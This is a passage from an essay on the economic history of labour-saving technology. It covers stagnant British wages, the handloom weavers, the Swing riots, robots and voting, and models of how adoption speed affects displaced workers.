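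Their estimates imply that before industrialisation, a 10 per cent rise in population lowered wages by about 7 per cent. England's population grew by about 10 per cent a decade between 1740 and 1860, while productivity grew by only 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and 5 per cent after 1810. By 1860 the same rise in population lowered wages by only about 4.5 per cent, because coal had replaced firewood and draught animals, which had needed land for wood and fodder. Wages could therefore stagnate without employers taking a larger share of income.

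Most of the wage pause that Bouscasse and colleagues explain came before the years that Allen finds worst, because they use Clark's daily wages for unskilled building workers, which were flat in the eighteenth century and rose sharply after 1800. They also assume that employers pay workers exactly what the last worker hired adds to output, which rules out the possibility that employers used their power to hold wages down.

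War and bad harvests also made food expensive. Britain fought France for most of the years between 1793 and 1815, and several harvests failed in that period. From 1815 until 1846 the Corn Laws restricted grain imports. High food prices reduce the consumption wage but have little effect on the product wage, so they may account for part of the difference that Crafts found.

Tariffs alone are probably too small a cause to explain why wages lagged behind output. Suppose the Corn Laws made bread and flour a quarter more expensive. A family that spent 28.5 per cent of its income on them would have lost about 7 per cent of its purchasing power. But if output per worker rose by 39 per cent and real wages by 18 per cent, wages in 1840 would have had to be about 18 per cent higher to keep pace. The timing doesn't fit either, because wages began to recover before Parliament repealed the Corn Laws and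 long before cheap American grain arrived in the 1870s. War better explains the first fifteen years of the century, when even the optimists' figures show little progress.

### The handloom weavers

Average pay can stay flat while some trades prosper and others collapse. Handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home, saw their trade prosper and then collapse within a single lifetime. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 machines had cut that to 300. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but there was not yet a good machine to weave it. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver might earn 40 shillings for four days' work. The trade was easy to learn and cheap to enter, and it attracted many former spinners. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, the number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to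 240,000 in 1820.

Weavers' average weekly earnings then fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, while cotton factory workers went on earning a little over 120. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly wage would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers had petitioned for help and had reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them gave much the same account. Some weavers worked fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week, to make up for the lower rates.

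Acemoglu and Johnson link the collapse in handloom weavers' pay to the spread of the power loom, which wove cloth by steam or water power in a factory, but the dates fit only in part. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers. Even if each power loom had done the work of seven weavers, as the better machines of the mid-1820s did, together they would have replaced about 17,000 people. Yet by 1815 average pay in the cotton industry had already fallen by a quarter from its 1806 level, although factory wages had held steady. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, denies that machinery caused the distress behind the weavers' strike of 1813, and adds that weavers' low pay delayed the power loom's arrival.

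A better explanation for the early fall is that too many people had taken up weaving. Mechanical spinning had drawn them in by creating a boom, so machines were still indirectly responsible. After 1820 the power loom made any recovery impossible. Britain had 14,000 power looms in that year and at least 100,000 by 1833. One boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

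The weavers were slow to leave the trade. They still numbered about 240,000 in 1831 and fell to 40,000 by 1850, a drop of roughly 9 per cent a year. Some of that drop was old weavers dying or retiring, so the rate at which weavers moved to other work was even lower. Many weavers disliked factory discipline, but a shortage of other work probably mattered more. Cotton factories employed only 126,000 people in 1820, many of them women and children. MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) notes that no other industry was booming, least of all in Lancashire, where many of the weavers lived.

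The handloom weavers' losses had little effect on national average pay. Britain had roughly six million workers in 1820, and about 4 per cent of them were handloom weavers. If the weavers had started on average pay and lost half of it, the national average would have fallen by 2 per cent. If they had started on twice the average, it would have fallen by 4 per cent. An annual rise of a quarter of one per cent for everyone else would offset even the larger loss within sixteen years. Other groups were doing better. Crafts cites estimates that lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, grew from 9 per cent of all families in 1798 to 15 per cent in 1846.

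### Why Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the day, at first thought machinery posed no danger to workers. The first edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*, in 1817, did not mention any, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor". He retracted this view in a chapter added to the third edition in 1821. He now argued that a machine could raise its owner's profit while shrinking the fund from which employers paid wages, and so leave workers without jobs.

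Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on poor relief while weavers were petitioning and protesting. He had rejected the same argument in 1817, when the economist John Barton put it to him in a letter, so events seem more likely than theory to have changed his view. The evidence is circumstantial, since nobody has found a statement by Ricardo that the weavers were the reason. On another reading of the new chapter, Ricardo still expected higher productivity to lead to more saving and eventually to more demand for labour, which is close to the mechanism Allen describes.

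Ricardo's early optimism about machinery made sense in the age of the spinning machine, which made the next stage of work, weaving by hand, more valuable. When the power loom arrived, spinning was already mechanised and no neighbouring trade needed more workers. Wages depend on the marginal product of labour, the output that one more worker would add, and this can fall even as average output per worker rises. Suppose ten handloom weavers make ten pieces of cloth a day, and a factory with power looms then makes thirty pieces with three people. Output per worker has risen tenfold, but an eleventh handloom weaver would add almost nothing worth paying for.

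### Death and disease in the towns

Wage series leave out living conditions. Between 1801 and 1831 Leeds grew from 53,000 people to 123,000 and Bradford from 29,000 to 77,000, and Manchester's population quadrupled in the first half of the century. In parts of Manchester, 7,095 people shared 33 privies, or 215 people to each. Cholera and typhus spread easily, and Acemoglu and Johnson report that death rates in the growing textile towns rose from the 1820s. William Farr, who compiled the first official life tables, put life expectancy around 1841 at 41 years in England and Wales, 45 in rural Surrey and 26 in Liverpool.

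Heights suggest a similar setback. Historians who have studied soldiers' measurements disagree about the eighteenth century, but most find that men born around 1840 were shorter than men born around 1820. Unlike the skeletons of early farmers, this evidence is weakened by the fact that soldiers were volunteers. When civilian jobs were plentiful, the army attracted mainly the poorest men, who were also the shortest, so the average height of recruits could fall while the nation's did not.

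The shortage of capital that Allen describes helps to explain poor living conditions in the towns as well as stagnant wages. Builders put up houses as cheaply as they could, and most sewers came decades later. The statistics might show a pay rise for a labourer who moved from a village to Manchester, although he and his children could expect shorter lives. Mortality was worst where industry grew fastest, so a wage index that ignores it makes the pause look milder than it was.

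### What the machines did and did not do

Machines cannot explain most of the standstill in average pay before 1830, because too few people worked with or competed against them. Population growth explains more, and Allen and Bouscasse et al. agree on this, though for different reasons. In Allen's model, the extra people needed houses and equipment that the country was slow to supply, while in Bouscasse et al.'s they crowded onto a fixed amount of land. Whether a fast-growing population would suffer the same way today depends on which model is right, since a housing shortage can end within a generation.

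New techniques probably kept average pay from falling. Crafts estimates that, before industrialisation, population growth as fast as that between 1770 and 1820 would have cut real wages by about 25 per cent. Instead they rose by about 12 per cent, which left them about 50 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. Better farming and trade explain some of this difference, and the estimate assumes that the old relationship between population and wages still held.

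Machines clearly ruined particular trades. The power loom destroyed the handloom weavers' trade after 1820, and threshing machines took winter earnings from many farm labourers, which led to riots. Factories also drew people into towns that could not house them safely. Acemoglu and Johnson add that workers fared badly because they had no bargaining power, since combining to demand higher wages was a crime until 1824 and fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. That may well have held down pay in the mills, but it is a weaker explanation of when the pause in wage growth ended, because average wages began to rise steadily about thirty years before many urban workmen got the vote.

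The transition therefore lasted longer for some workers than for others. For the average worker it lasted about forty years, and the loss was mostly relative. Weavers suffered an absolute loss of about three-quarters of their peak earnings, and it outlasted their trade. Factory pay in the cotton industry hardly rose between 1820 and 1850, so a weaver's child who took a job in a mill earned about half of what a weaver had earned in 1806.

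## Do labour-saving machines cause riots and political upheaval?

The handloom weavers lost about three-quarters of their peak earnings, and most responded by petitioning Parliament and working longer hours. The farm labourers of southern and eastern England lost only the part of their income that came from threshing grain in winter, yet in 1830 they began the largest wave of unrest in English history. The size of a loss therefore does not determine whether people turn to violence. The threshing machine is the best-studied case of a labour-saving machine (one that produces the same output with less work) setting off riots.

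### The Swing riots

Labourers threshed grain by hand, swinging a flail to loosen it from the husk, and this work supplied up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but more farmers bought the machines after 1810 as prices fell. A horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of five, and a water-driven one the work of ten. Women and boys could tend the machines, so the machines created no skilled jobs for the men they displaced.

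The Swing riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and were named after "Captain Swing", an invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers. Over the next two years there were about 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put the rising down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

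Historians had long named several causes besides the machines. The spring and summer of 1830 were unusually wet, the harvest was poor, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had arrived. Landowners had enclosed much of the common land where labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Irish migrants competed for work, and poor relief, which might have kept the peace, was under strain.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, studied how much threshing machines contributed to the riots by comparing the machines' locations with a record of the riots in 9,674 parishes. Nobody had kept a register of the machines, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes, either for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers listing their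 customers, and added the machines mentioned in official surveys of farming.

The probability of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with at least one. The gap remained after Caprettini and Voth allowed for population density, the share of people working in farming and the distance from the first riots. In their estimates, each extra machine was associated with about 0.35 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

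### Using clay soil to isolate the effect of machines

This comparison could understate the effect of machines, because farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying them. It could also overstate the effect, because something else about a parish, such as harsh employers, may have led to both machines and riots. Economists deal with such problems by looking for an instrument, something that changes how many machines a place has but affects rioting in no other way.

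Caprettini and Voth used soil type to estimate how much threshing machines contributed to riots. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on the heavy clay found in much of Britain. Parishes on clay therefore had less use for the machines, for reasons unrelated to the mood of their labourers. On average, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than one with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, each machine accounts for about 6.4 riots (0.218 divided by 0.034).

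The argument assumes that heavy soil affected unrest only through the machines, and Caprettini and Voth tested this as far as the records allow. Parishes with more heavy soil were no different in poor relief, population density, occupations or the share of land under cereals. Before 1830 they had about as much unrest as other parishes, and a difference appeared only after the machines had spread. It is harder to rule out an effect of the poor harvest of 1830, which may have hurt wheat-growing parishes more than others, whether or not they had machines.

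The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is also too large to take literally. The newspapers and surveys recorded about 600 machines, which at that rate would have caused about 3,800 riots, more than took place. The rate is too high partly because the advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had ever advertised one, so each recorded machine probably represents several others. But counting the missing machines lowers the number of riots per machine without lowering the total attributed to machines. The low end of the estimate's margin of error, about 3.2 riots per machine, still implies that machines caused nearly two-thirds of the riots, while the simple comparison, at 0.35 per machine, implies 7 per cent. Machines were clearly a cause of the Swing riots, but the share they caused could lie almost anywhere between those figures.

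No machine appears in the records for 94.7 per cent of parishes, and about nine in ten of the parishes that rioted were among them. Some of these parishes had machines that nobody advertised, but many probably rioted because their neighbours did. Parishes closer to the first outbreak had more riots, as did densely populated ones, where it was easier to gather a crowd.

### Enclosure, factory jobs and the harvest

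Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes into two halves by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres, and found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the nearer half. They explain this using the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people facing a decline can leave ("exit") or protest ("voice"). A thresher near a factory town could look for work there, whereas one in rural Wiltshire had few places to go.

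Enclosure had the opposite effect. Where landowners had enclosed more of the land, each machine was associated with more riots, probably because labourers who could not keep a cow on the common depended entirely on wages. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, because the soil method is too weak when applied to only half the parishes at a time. The results fit the earlier distinction between adoption and reallocation, since the same machine caused less unrest where the people it displaced could move to other work.

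The timing of the riots suggests that machines alone were not enough to cause them. Farmers had been buying machines in growing numbers for twenty years before the wave of riots came, in the autumn after a wet summer and two foreign revolutions. Caprettini and Voth describe the loss of threshing work as rapid, but it was slow compared with the outbreak that followed. The harvest and the news from abroad explain the timing better than the machines do, though the machines help to explain where people rioted.

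### The Luddites

The Luddites, who smashed textile machinery between 1811 and 1813, are more famous than Captain Swing's followers, but the cause of their revolt is less certain. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) treats the rising as resistance to displacement by machines, and notes that the government sent 12,000 troops against it, more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's forces in Spain and Portugal in 1808. But power looms were still too rare in 1813 to have put many weavers out of work, and the rising came during a long war, when food was expensive. *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) cites other historians who consider mechanisation only one of many causes.

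The Luddites did not stop the spread of machinery. Frey and colleagues point out that earlier rulers had often banned labour-saving inventions for fear of unrest, but the British government consistently sided with the inventors because it thought machinery vital to the country's trade. Repressing the unrest therefore helped keep the transition going. Frey and colleagues wonder whether industrialisation could have happened if ordinary workers had had the vote.

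### How riots can lead to reform

Unrest may also change the political system. In 1830 at most 3 per cent of the English population could vote, and apart from Liverpool the big industrial cities outside London had no Members of Parliament of their own. The Whigs, one of the two main factions in Parliament, wanted limited reform, and the Tories opposed any. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have proposed a reason why people in power might still agree to share it. If landowners facing a riot promise higher wages, the rioters know the landowners can break the promise once the crowd has gone home. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it. The right to vote is much harder to take back, so granting it may calm a threat of revolution when promises would not.

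Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, studied whether the Swing riots helped bring about the Great Reform Act of 1832. Most of the riots fell between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the 1831 election was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies, then tested whether the Whigs and their Radical allies gained more seats where there had been more riots, after accounting for their results in 1830.

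The riots increased the pro-reform share of seats. A straightforward comparison attributes about half of the rise to them. Aidt and Franck also used travel time by road from Sevenoaks in Kent as an instrument, because the riots had spread outwards along the roads. That method gives effects two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole rise. They also checked that the riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which came before most of the riots.

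The larger estimates have not held up well. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, re-analysed the data and concluded that the gap between the two methods is an artefact of the calculation, which assumes that each riot has the same effect everywhere and that effects add up linearly. That leaves the estimate from the simple comparison, which is still sizeable but more open to the objection that riot-prone areas differed from others in some way that also favoured the Whigs.

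Parliament was under other pressures besides fear of revolution. The Commons first approved the reform bill on 22 March 1831, by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, studied how individual members voted that day and found evidence that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform influenced them. The 1831 election then gave the Whigs a secure majority, but the House of Lords rejected the bill. It became law only after middle-class campaigners helped to organise another wave of urban unrest in May 1832 and the king promised to appoint enough new lords to pass it.

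The Act raised the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent, but still excluded farm labourers. The Whig government that passed it had also put down the riots. The labourers took the risks and the punishment, while shopkeepers, tenant farmers and the industrial cities got the benefits. Threats of revolution may have prompted reform elsewhere too. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, reports that credible threats did so in nineteenth-century Europe and later in Africa.

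### Robots, imports and votes

Unlike the Swing rioters, workers who lose out today can vote, so recent researchers have mostly looked for a political effect in elections. Frey and colleagues studied the 2016 American presidential election. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people travel to work, and estimated how much each zone's exposure to industrial robots had grown since 2011. If a quarter of a zone's workers make cars, and carmakers across the country add four robots per thousand workers, the zone's exposure rises by one robot per thousand workers. They compared the change in exposure with the change in the Republican share of the vote between 2012 and 2016.

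In the preferred estimate, each extra unit of exposure to robots added 1.3 percentage points to Donald Trump's share of the vote. This estimate uses each zone's mix of industries in 1980 to reduce the risk that a recent local misfortune explains both robot use and votes. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure would have swung to Trump by about 0.9 points more than one at the 25th percentile. A simple comparison of counties within the same state gives about 0.4 points. A check based on robot use in Europe is too imprecise to help once it accounts for the other influences on voting.

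Frey and colleagues calculate that if exposure to robots had barely grown, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency. The outcome depends on Pennsylvania, which she would have won by 0.01 per cent, or about 600 votes out of six million. Without it, Trump would still have won by 280 electoral votes to 258. The election was so close that almost anything worth half a percentage point could have decided it, so the claim that robots shifted votes is more secure than the claim that they changed the winner.

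Cheap imports displace workers much as machines do, and they have had similar effects. Between 2000 and 2010 China's share of the world's manufactured exports rose from 4.8 to 15.1 per cent. *Importing Political Polarization* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compared American areas whose industries were more and less exposed to this competition, and isolated the part of the increase that came from China's own productivity growth. In the more exposed areas, viewers turned to the conservative Fox News channel, and campaign donations came increasingly from the far left and far right. Those areas also became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress in every election from 2010 to 2016, and their counties shifted towards the Republican presidential candidate.

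Where import competition rose, counties with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and counties where minorities made up the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats, in both cases at the expense of moderate Democrats. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". Support for protectionism rose with import competition in both Republican and Democratic districts. The effect on the Republicans' total share of the congressional vote was small, and they gained seats mainly by doing better in closely contested districts.

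Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job doesn't reliably show how much automation has hurt them, because someone who would once have worked in a car plant may now be unemployed or serving fast food. They therefore estimated which jobs each voter would probably have held before robots were adopted, based on employment patterns at that time. They measured each voter's exposure by combining these estimates with how easily machines can do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. More exposed voters tended to support the radical right more, even after allowing for their attitudes to immigration, social status and globalisation.

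An earlier version of the work, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig's *We Were The Robots* (2019), found that left-wing parties gained nothing from automation, although they promise to compensate people who lose out, and that the mainstream left may have lost votes. It suggests that governments' lack of money made promises of redistribution less believable, and that automation shrank the unionised workforce that had connected factory workers to left-wing parties. Stanig treats the role of unions as a suspicion still to be tested. Economic distress also seems to turn some people against immigrants. In one experiment, participants proposed laying off more immigrant workers when the layoffs were due to automation than when they were due to a general restructuring. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig and his co-workers describe automation as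 one of many causes of the shift to the radical right.

All of these studies compare more exposed places or people with less exposed ones, so they would miss any effect robots had on the whole country, such as making everyone more anxious or making cars cheaper. They therefore show that displacement changes who votes for radical parties, but are weaker evidence about how large those parties would be without it. They also concern factory robots and manufactured imports, which hit particular towns, whereas AI may affect office workers spread over many places. Colantone sees one reason for hope. Import competition ruined whole industrial districts, but he told Bocconi University that firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, and their profits could in principle pay for compensation.

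### Electricity and strikes in Sweden

In early twentieth-century Sweden, a major new technology produced conflict of a different kind. The electricity grid reached less than 5 per cent of parishes in 1906 and more than 40 per cent by 1916. Molinder and colleagues made use of the route of the first main line, which the state laid between two large waterfalls. Parishes in between got electricity early simply because they lay on the route, and before the line came they had been much like the rest of the country.

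Access to the line raised the number of strikes by about 11 per cent and the number of strikers by about 42 per cent. But most of the extra strikes were what Molinder and colleagues call offensive, with workers demanding higher pay. Strikes against wage cuts and layoffs rose by only about 3 per cent. Among all the Swedish strikes, they found only two that might have aimed to block a machine.

In Sweden, electricity had made workers more valuable. The labour force in connected parishes grew by about 11 per cent, and farming's share of the population fell by 2.3 percentage points as people moved into other work. Strikes increased in industry and services, where employers needed more workers, but hardly at all on farms, where electric motors were replacing hand threshers. The loss of threshing work had led to arson in England, but Swedish threshers, like English ones who lived near factory towns,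 could find other jobs.

A labourer whose job is disappearing has little to gain by striking, so the quiet on the farms does not prove that nobody there suffered. Swedish strike statistics also leave out violence, such as the 1908 bombing of a ship in Malmö with British strikebreakers aboard. In 1909, more than 300,000 workers joined a general strike and lost. Electrification probably made Swedish workers more assertive rather than more desperate, but the strike records cannot show how peaceful they were.

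### Did the English riot less when wages stood still?

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) claims that England had fewer riots during Engels' pause, in the early 1800s, than it did some decades afterwards, when workers' pay was rising fast. It also claims that the Chartists, who campaigned for working men to have the vote, gained ground only once wages had started to rise in the 1840s. If stagnant pay caused unrest, we would expect more of it during the pause. On The Economist's view, machine-breaking was not unusual, because people have always rioted and gone on strike.

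The article gives no source for its count of riots, which makes the claim hard to judge. England's population grew quickly, so the number of riots could have risen while riots per person fell. Newspapers also multiplied, so a riot in 1860 might have been reported when a similar one in 1805 was not. The answer also depends heavily on the years chosen. Caprettini and Voth's search of newspapers found roughly 680 arson attacks and assaults on machines between 1758 and 1829, about four-fifths of them in the 1820s. The Swing riots followed in 1830, when average pay had been nearly flat for decades. Arson and machine-breaking therefore peaked late in the pause in pay growth rather than after it, although other kinds of riot may have followed a different pattern.

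The Economist's claim that hardship and unrest have no simple relationship is better supported. People with rising pay can afford to organise, and employers who need them have reason to listen, as in Sweden. People may stay calm because they are content or because they see no chance of winning.

### Can fast growth itself be destabilising?

The economist Mancur Olson argued more generally in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963) that fast economic growth can destabilize poor countries, though many people at the time expected it to make them more stable. He thought fast growth moves many people up and down the social order at once. The newly rich then want political power to match their money, and the newly poor resent losing what they had. Growth also draws people away from the villages and extended families that used to support them in bad years.

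Average income can rise while most people become poorer. Suppose ten families each earn 10 shillings a week, and a new technology raises one family's income to 30 shillings but lowers the other nine to 9 shillings each. The average rises by 11 per cent, but nine of the ten families have a grievance. In Britain, mill owners gained and handloom weavers lost in roughly this way, though most British workers did not lose in absolute terms.

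Olson's argument explains how a country can become richer and more turbulent at the same time, but growth does not always bring turbulence. American income per person grew by 2.5 per cent a year in the middle of the twentieth century, the fastest ever for a leading economy. According to The Economist, the share of workers shifting between industries or occupations was at times more than twice as high as today. Yet people remember the period for rising wages and unpolarised politics. Workers lost jobs quickly but also found new ones, mostly better paid. Upheaval seems to depend on how many people are worse off for a long time, and fast growth raises that number only when the gains go to a few or the losers cannot move to new work.

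### Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany

Writers who warn that technological change can bring down governments often cite Russia before 1917 and Germany before 1933. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, an article about AI-controlled robots, uses both to illustrate what happens when institutions adjust more slowly than production. Liu also says that neither case establishes a simple path from technology to political breakdown.

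Russia industrialised quickly in the late nineteenth century under a government that gave its people little representation and put down protest by force. That fits Olson's description well. But the 1905 revolution came during a losing war with Japan, and the 1917 revolutions during the First World War, so it is hard to say whether a Russia at peace would have absorbed its new factory workers, as Sweden did.

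Germany is a weaker example of a technological transition, because its unemployment came mainly from the Great Depression. Unemployment rose from just under 1.3 million in the summer of 1929 to more than 6 million by early 1932. Researchers disagree about how it was linked to the Nazi vote. *Climate of Hate*, a study of far-right voting and hate crime in modern Germany, reviews earlier research on the question. One study it cites found that the unemployed tended to vote for extreme parties in 1932, the Communists as well as the Nazis. Another found a link between unemployment and Nazi support in the elections of 1932 and 1933 but not in 1930, the year the Nazis first became a major party. The German case shows that a sudden loss of work on that scale can help to destroy a fragile democracy, but it is little evidence of the political effects of labour-saving machines.

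## Does a faster transition do more harm to workers than a slower one?

Millions of German workers lost their jobs in less than three years after 1929. Had those losses been spread over twenty years, many of the workers could have retired, moved or learned another trade first, so speed plausibly adds to the harm. Slow transitions can also be bad for workers. Europe's first farmers lost height over centuries, and the handloom weavers' decline took more than forty years. A clean test of the effect of speed would compare two places that lost the same jobs at different speeds, but very few such pairs exist. Economists have therefore relied mostly on models and on a few sudden shocks after which they could follow the people affected.

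A transition can be slow because firms take up a technology gradually, which gives workers time to adjust, or because workers need decades to move into the jobs it creates, which prolongs their losses.

### When adjustment waits for the young

In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (2024), Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar compared two waves of innovation in the United States. After 1900, electricity and the assembly line changed manufacturing, and after 1980, computers and communications equipment changed much of the rest of the economy. They estimated which occupations stood to gain from each wave by measuring the share of each occupation's employment in industries that relied on the new technology. They then used census records of men aged 16 to 64 to follow jobs and pay in those occupations for about forty years.

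In the factory era, employment in favoured occupations such as machinist and toolmaker grew quickly between 1900 and 1920. Older and younger men joined at similar rates, and pay rose little relative to other jobs. In the computer era, pay in favoured occupations such as scientist, manager and instructor rose relative to other jobs between 1980 and 2000. Employment in them grew faster than in other jobs only after 2000, and younger workers supplied all of the extra growth.

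Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to skill specificity, meaning how far the skills a technology rewards differ from those most workers already have. A carpenter could become a toolmaker in 1900 more easily than a machinist could become a scientist in 1980. When few experienced workers can switch, employers bid up the pay of those who have the right skills. The higher pay attracts young people who are still choosing what to learn, and employment in the new jobs grows only as fast as they replace retiring workers. If working lives last forty years, replacing half the workforce this way takes twenty years.

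They tested this with a model in which the two eras differ only in how strongly people already at work respond when pay in the favoured jobs rises. Setting this response to zero reproduces the computer era, and a larger value reproduces the factory era. Slow adjustment causes losses in this model because the gains arrive late and go mostly to people who have not yet started work. If a 1 per cent rise in relative pay drew 3 per cent more labour into the favoured jobs, instead of none, the loss from slow adjustment would shrink by a third.

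Two episodes are a small sample, and the first includes a world war and the Great Depression. The conclusions hold when Adão and colleagues measure exposure by an industry's use of electricity, which removes some of that concern. Their study also concerns the jobs that a technology favours, so it shows how quickly new work opened up but little about the people whose old work disappeared. If experienced workers cannot move to new jobs however long they have, slower adoption helps them mainly by letting them retire before their old jobs disappear.

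### A model of adoption speed

The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati has built a model to isolate the effect of speed. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, fixes the number of jobs that machines will eventually take and varies only how fast firms adopt them. Adoption follows a logistic curve, which starts slowly, speeds up in the middle and slows again as it nears completion. Let *a* be the share of the eventual automation that has already happened, and *k* the adoption speed. Each year *a* grows by

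*k* × *a* × (1 − *a*).

If machines eventually take a share *i* of all jobs, the share of workers who lose their jobs in a given year is *i* × *k* × *a* × (1 − *a*), where *a* is the fraction of adoption completed and *k* sets its speed. Displacement peaks at *i* × *k* ÷ 4, when adoption is half complete and *a* × (1 − *a*) reaches its maximum of one quarter.

The time adoption takes also depends only on *k*. The ratio of automated to not-yet-automated jobs grows at rate *k*. For adoption to go from 10 to 90 per cent, that ratio has to rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, which takes ln(81) ÷ *k* years, or about 4.4 ÷ *k*.

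Suppose machines will eventually take a fifth of all jobs, however quickly they are adopted. With *k* at 0.2, adoption takes 22 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, and job losses peak at 1 per cent of workers a year. With *k* at 1, it takes 4.4 years, and job losses peak at 5 per cent a year.

In the model, displaced workers wait for retraining. Each year some of them find new work, and others give up and never work again. They give up more readily when newly displaced workers arrive fast relative to the number moving into new jobs, and when pay in those jobs is low. Levy Yeyati derives four results:

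- Unemployment peaks higher when adoption is faster.
- More people leave work permanently.
- Pay in the jobs that remain falls further at first, as retrained workers crowd in, but ends up higher because fewer people are left to do them. Wage figures for those still in work can therefore make a fast transition look good.
- Firms adopt faster than is best for society, because no firm counts the crowding that its own layoffs cause.

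In his model, the better a country is at retraining people, the faster it should adopt new technology, so he wants governments to invest in retraining and then let adoption speed up, rather than simply hold technology back. His advice depends on retraining working, and its record is mixed.

### What happens if nobody gives up?

The model is purely theoretical, and its main result depends on assuming that people who give up never come back. If nobody gives up and a fifth of those out of work find a new job each year, the rate Levy Yeyati uses in a later paper, solving the equations for the two speeds gives the following results.

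| | Slow adoption (*k* = 0.2) | Fast adoption (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 10 to 90 per cent adopted | 22 | 4.4 |
| Workers displaced in the peak year | 1% | 5% |
| Workers displaced in total | 20% | 20% |
| Highest share of workers out of work at once | 4.3% | 11.3% |
| Average time out of work for each displaced worker | 5 years | 5 years |

Fast adoption produces a much higher peak in unemployment than slow adoption, which may matter a great deal for politics. But each displaced worker is out of work for five years on average at either speed, so the total amount of unemployment is the same.

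Including workers who give up does not by itself change this. If 5 per cent of those waiting gave up each year, one displaced worker in five would leave work for good at either speed. In the model, faster adoption raises the total harm only because each person becomes more likely to give up when displacement speeds up. Levy Yeyati gives reasons to expect this but assumes the size of the effect.

The model may also understate the harm of speed. Levy Yeyati describes a retraining system with limited capacity, but in his equations a worker's chance of retraining stays the same however many others are waiting. Suppose instead that training colleges had places for only 1 per cent of all workers a year. With slow adoption, displacement would never exceed 1 per cent a year, and nobody would wait. With fast adoption, a fifth of the workforce would need retraining within a few years, the last of them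 would get a place about sixteen years after the peak, and the average wait would be about six years. Speed would then do serious harm even if nobody gave up. Real systems probably fall between this assumption and the model's, since colleges can expand, but only gradually.

The best speed of adoption also depends on the ages of the displaced workers. *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) assumes that older workers complete retraining at only 60 per cent of the younger ones' rate and give up sooner. When three-quarters of the displaced are young, the best value of *k* is about 0.35, or roughly 13 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent adoption. When only 35 per cent are young, it is about 0.24, or 18 years. These figures come from assumed values, but it is plausible that a slower transition is better when more of the displaced are older, and this fits what Adão and colleagues found about who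 moved into computer-era jobs.

### How slowly do displaced workers move?

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) ties its model more closely to data. It studies workers in routine jobs, such as clerks, salespeople and machine operators, as computers and robots took over some of their tasks. Once a machine can do a job, employers will pay a worker no more than the machine costs, so pay in that job falls as the machine improves. Workers escape the falling pay by moving to work that automation has not affected, so their losses depend on how quickly they move.

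No survey directly measures how quickly workers move to other jobs, so the rate is inferred from pay. Americans who held routine jobs in 1985 had 16 per cent slower wage growth by 2007 than similar people in other jobs, which is about 70 per cent of the relative fall in pay for the routine jobs themselves. If these workers had been able to move easily, they would have avoided most of that fall. Matching these figures requires a reallocation rate of only 2.7 per cent a year. The same method gives 1.8 per cent for American workers whose industries faced competition from China.

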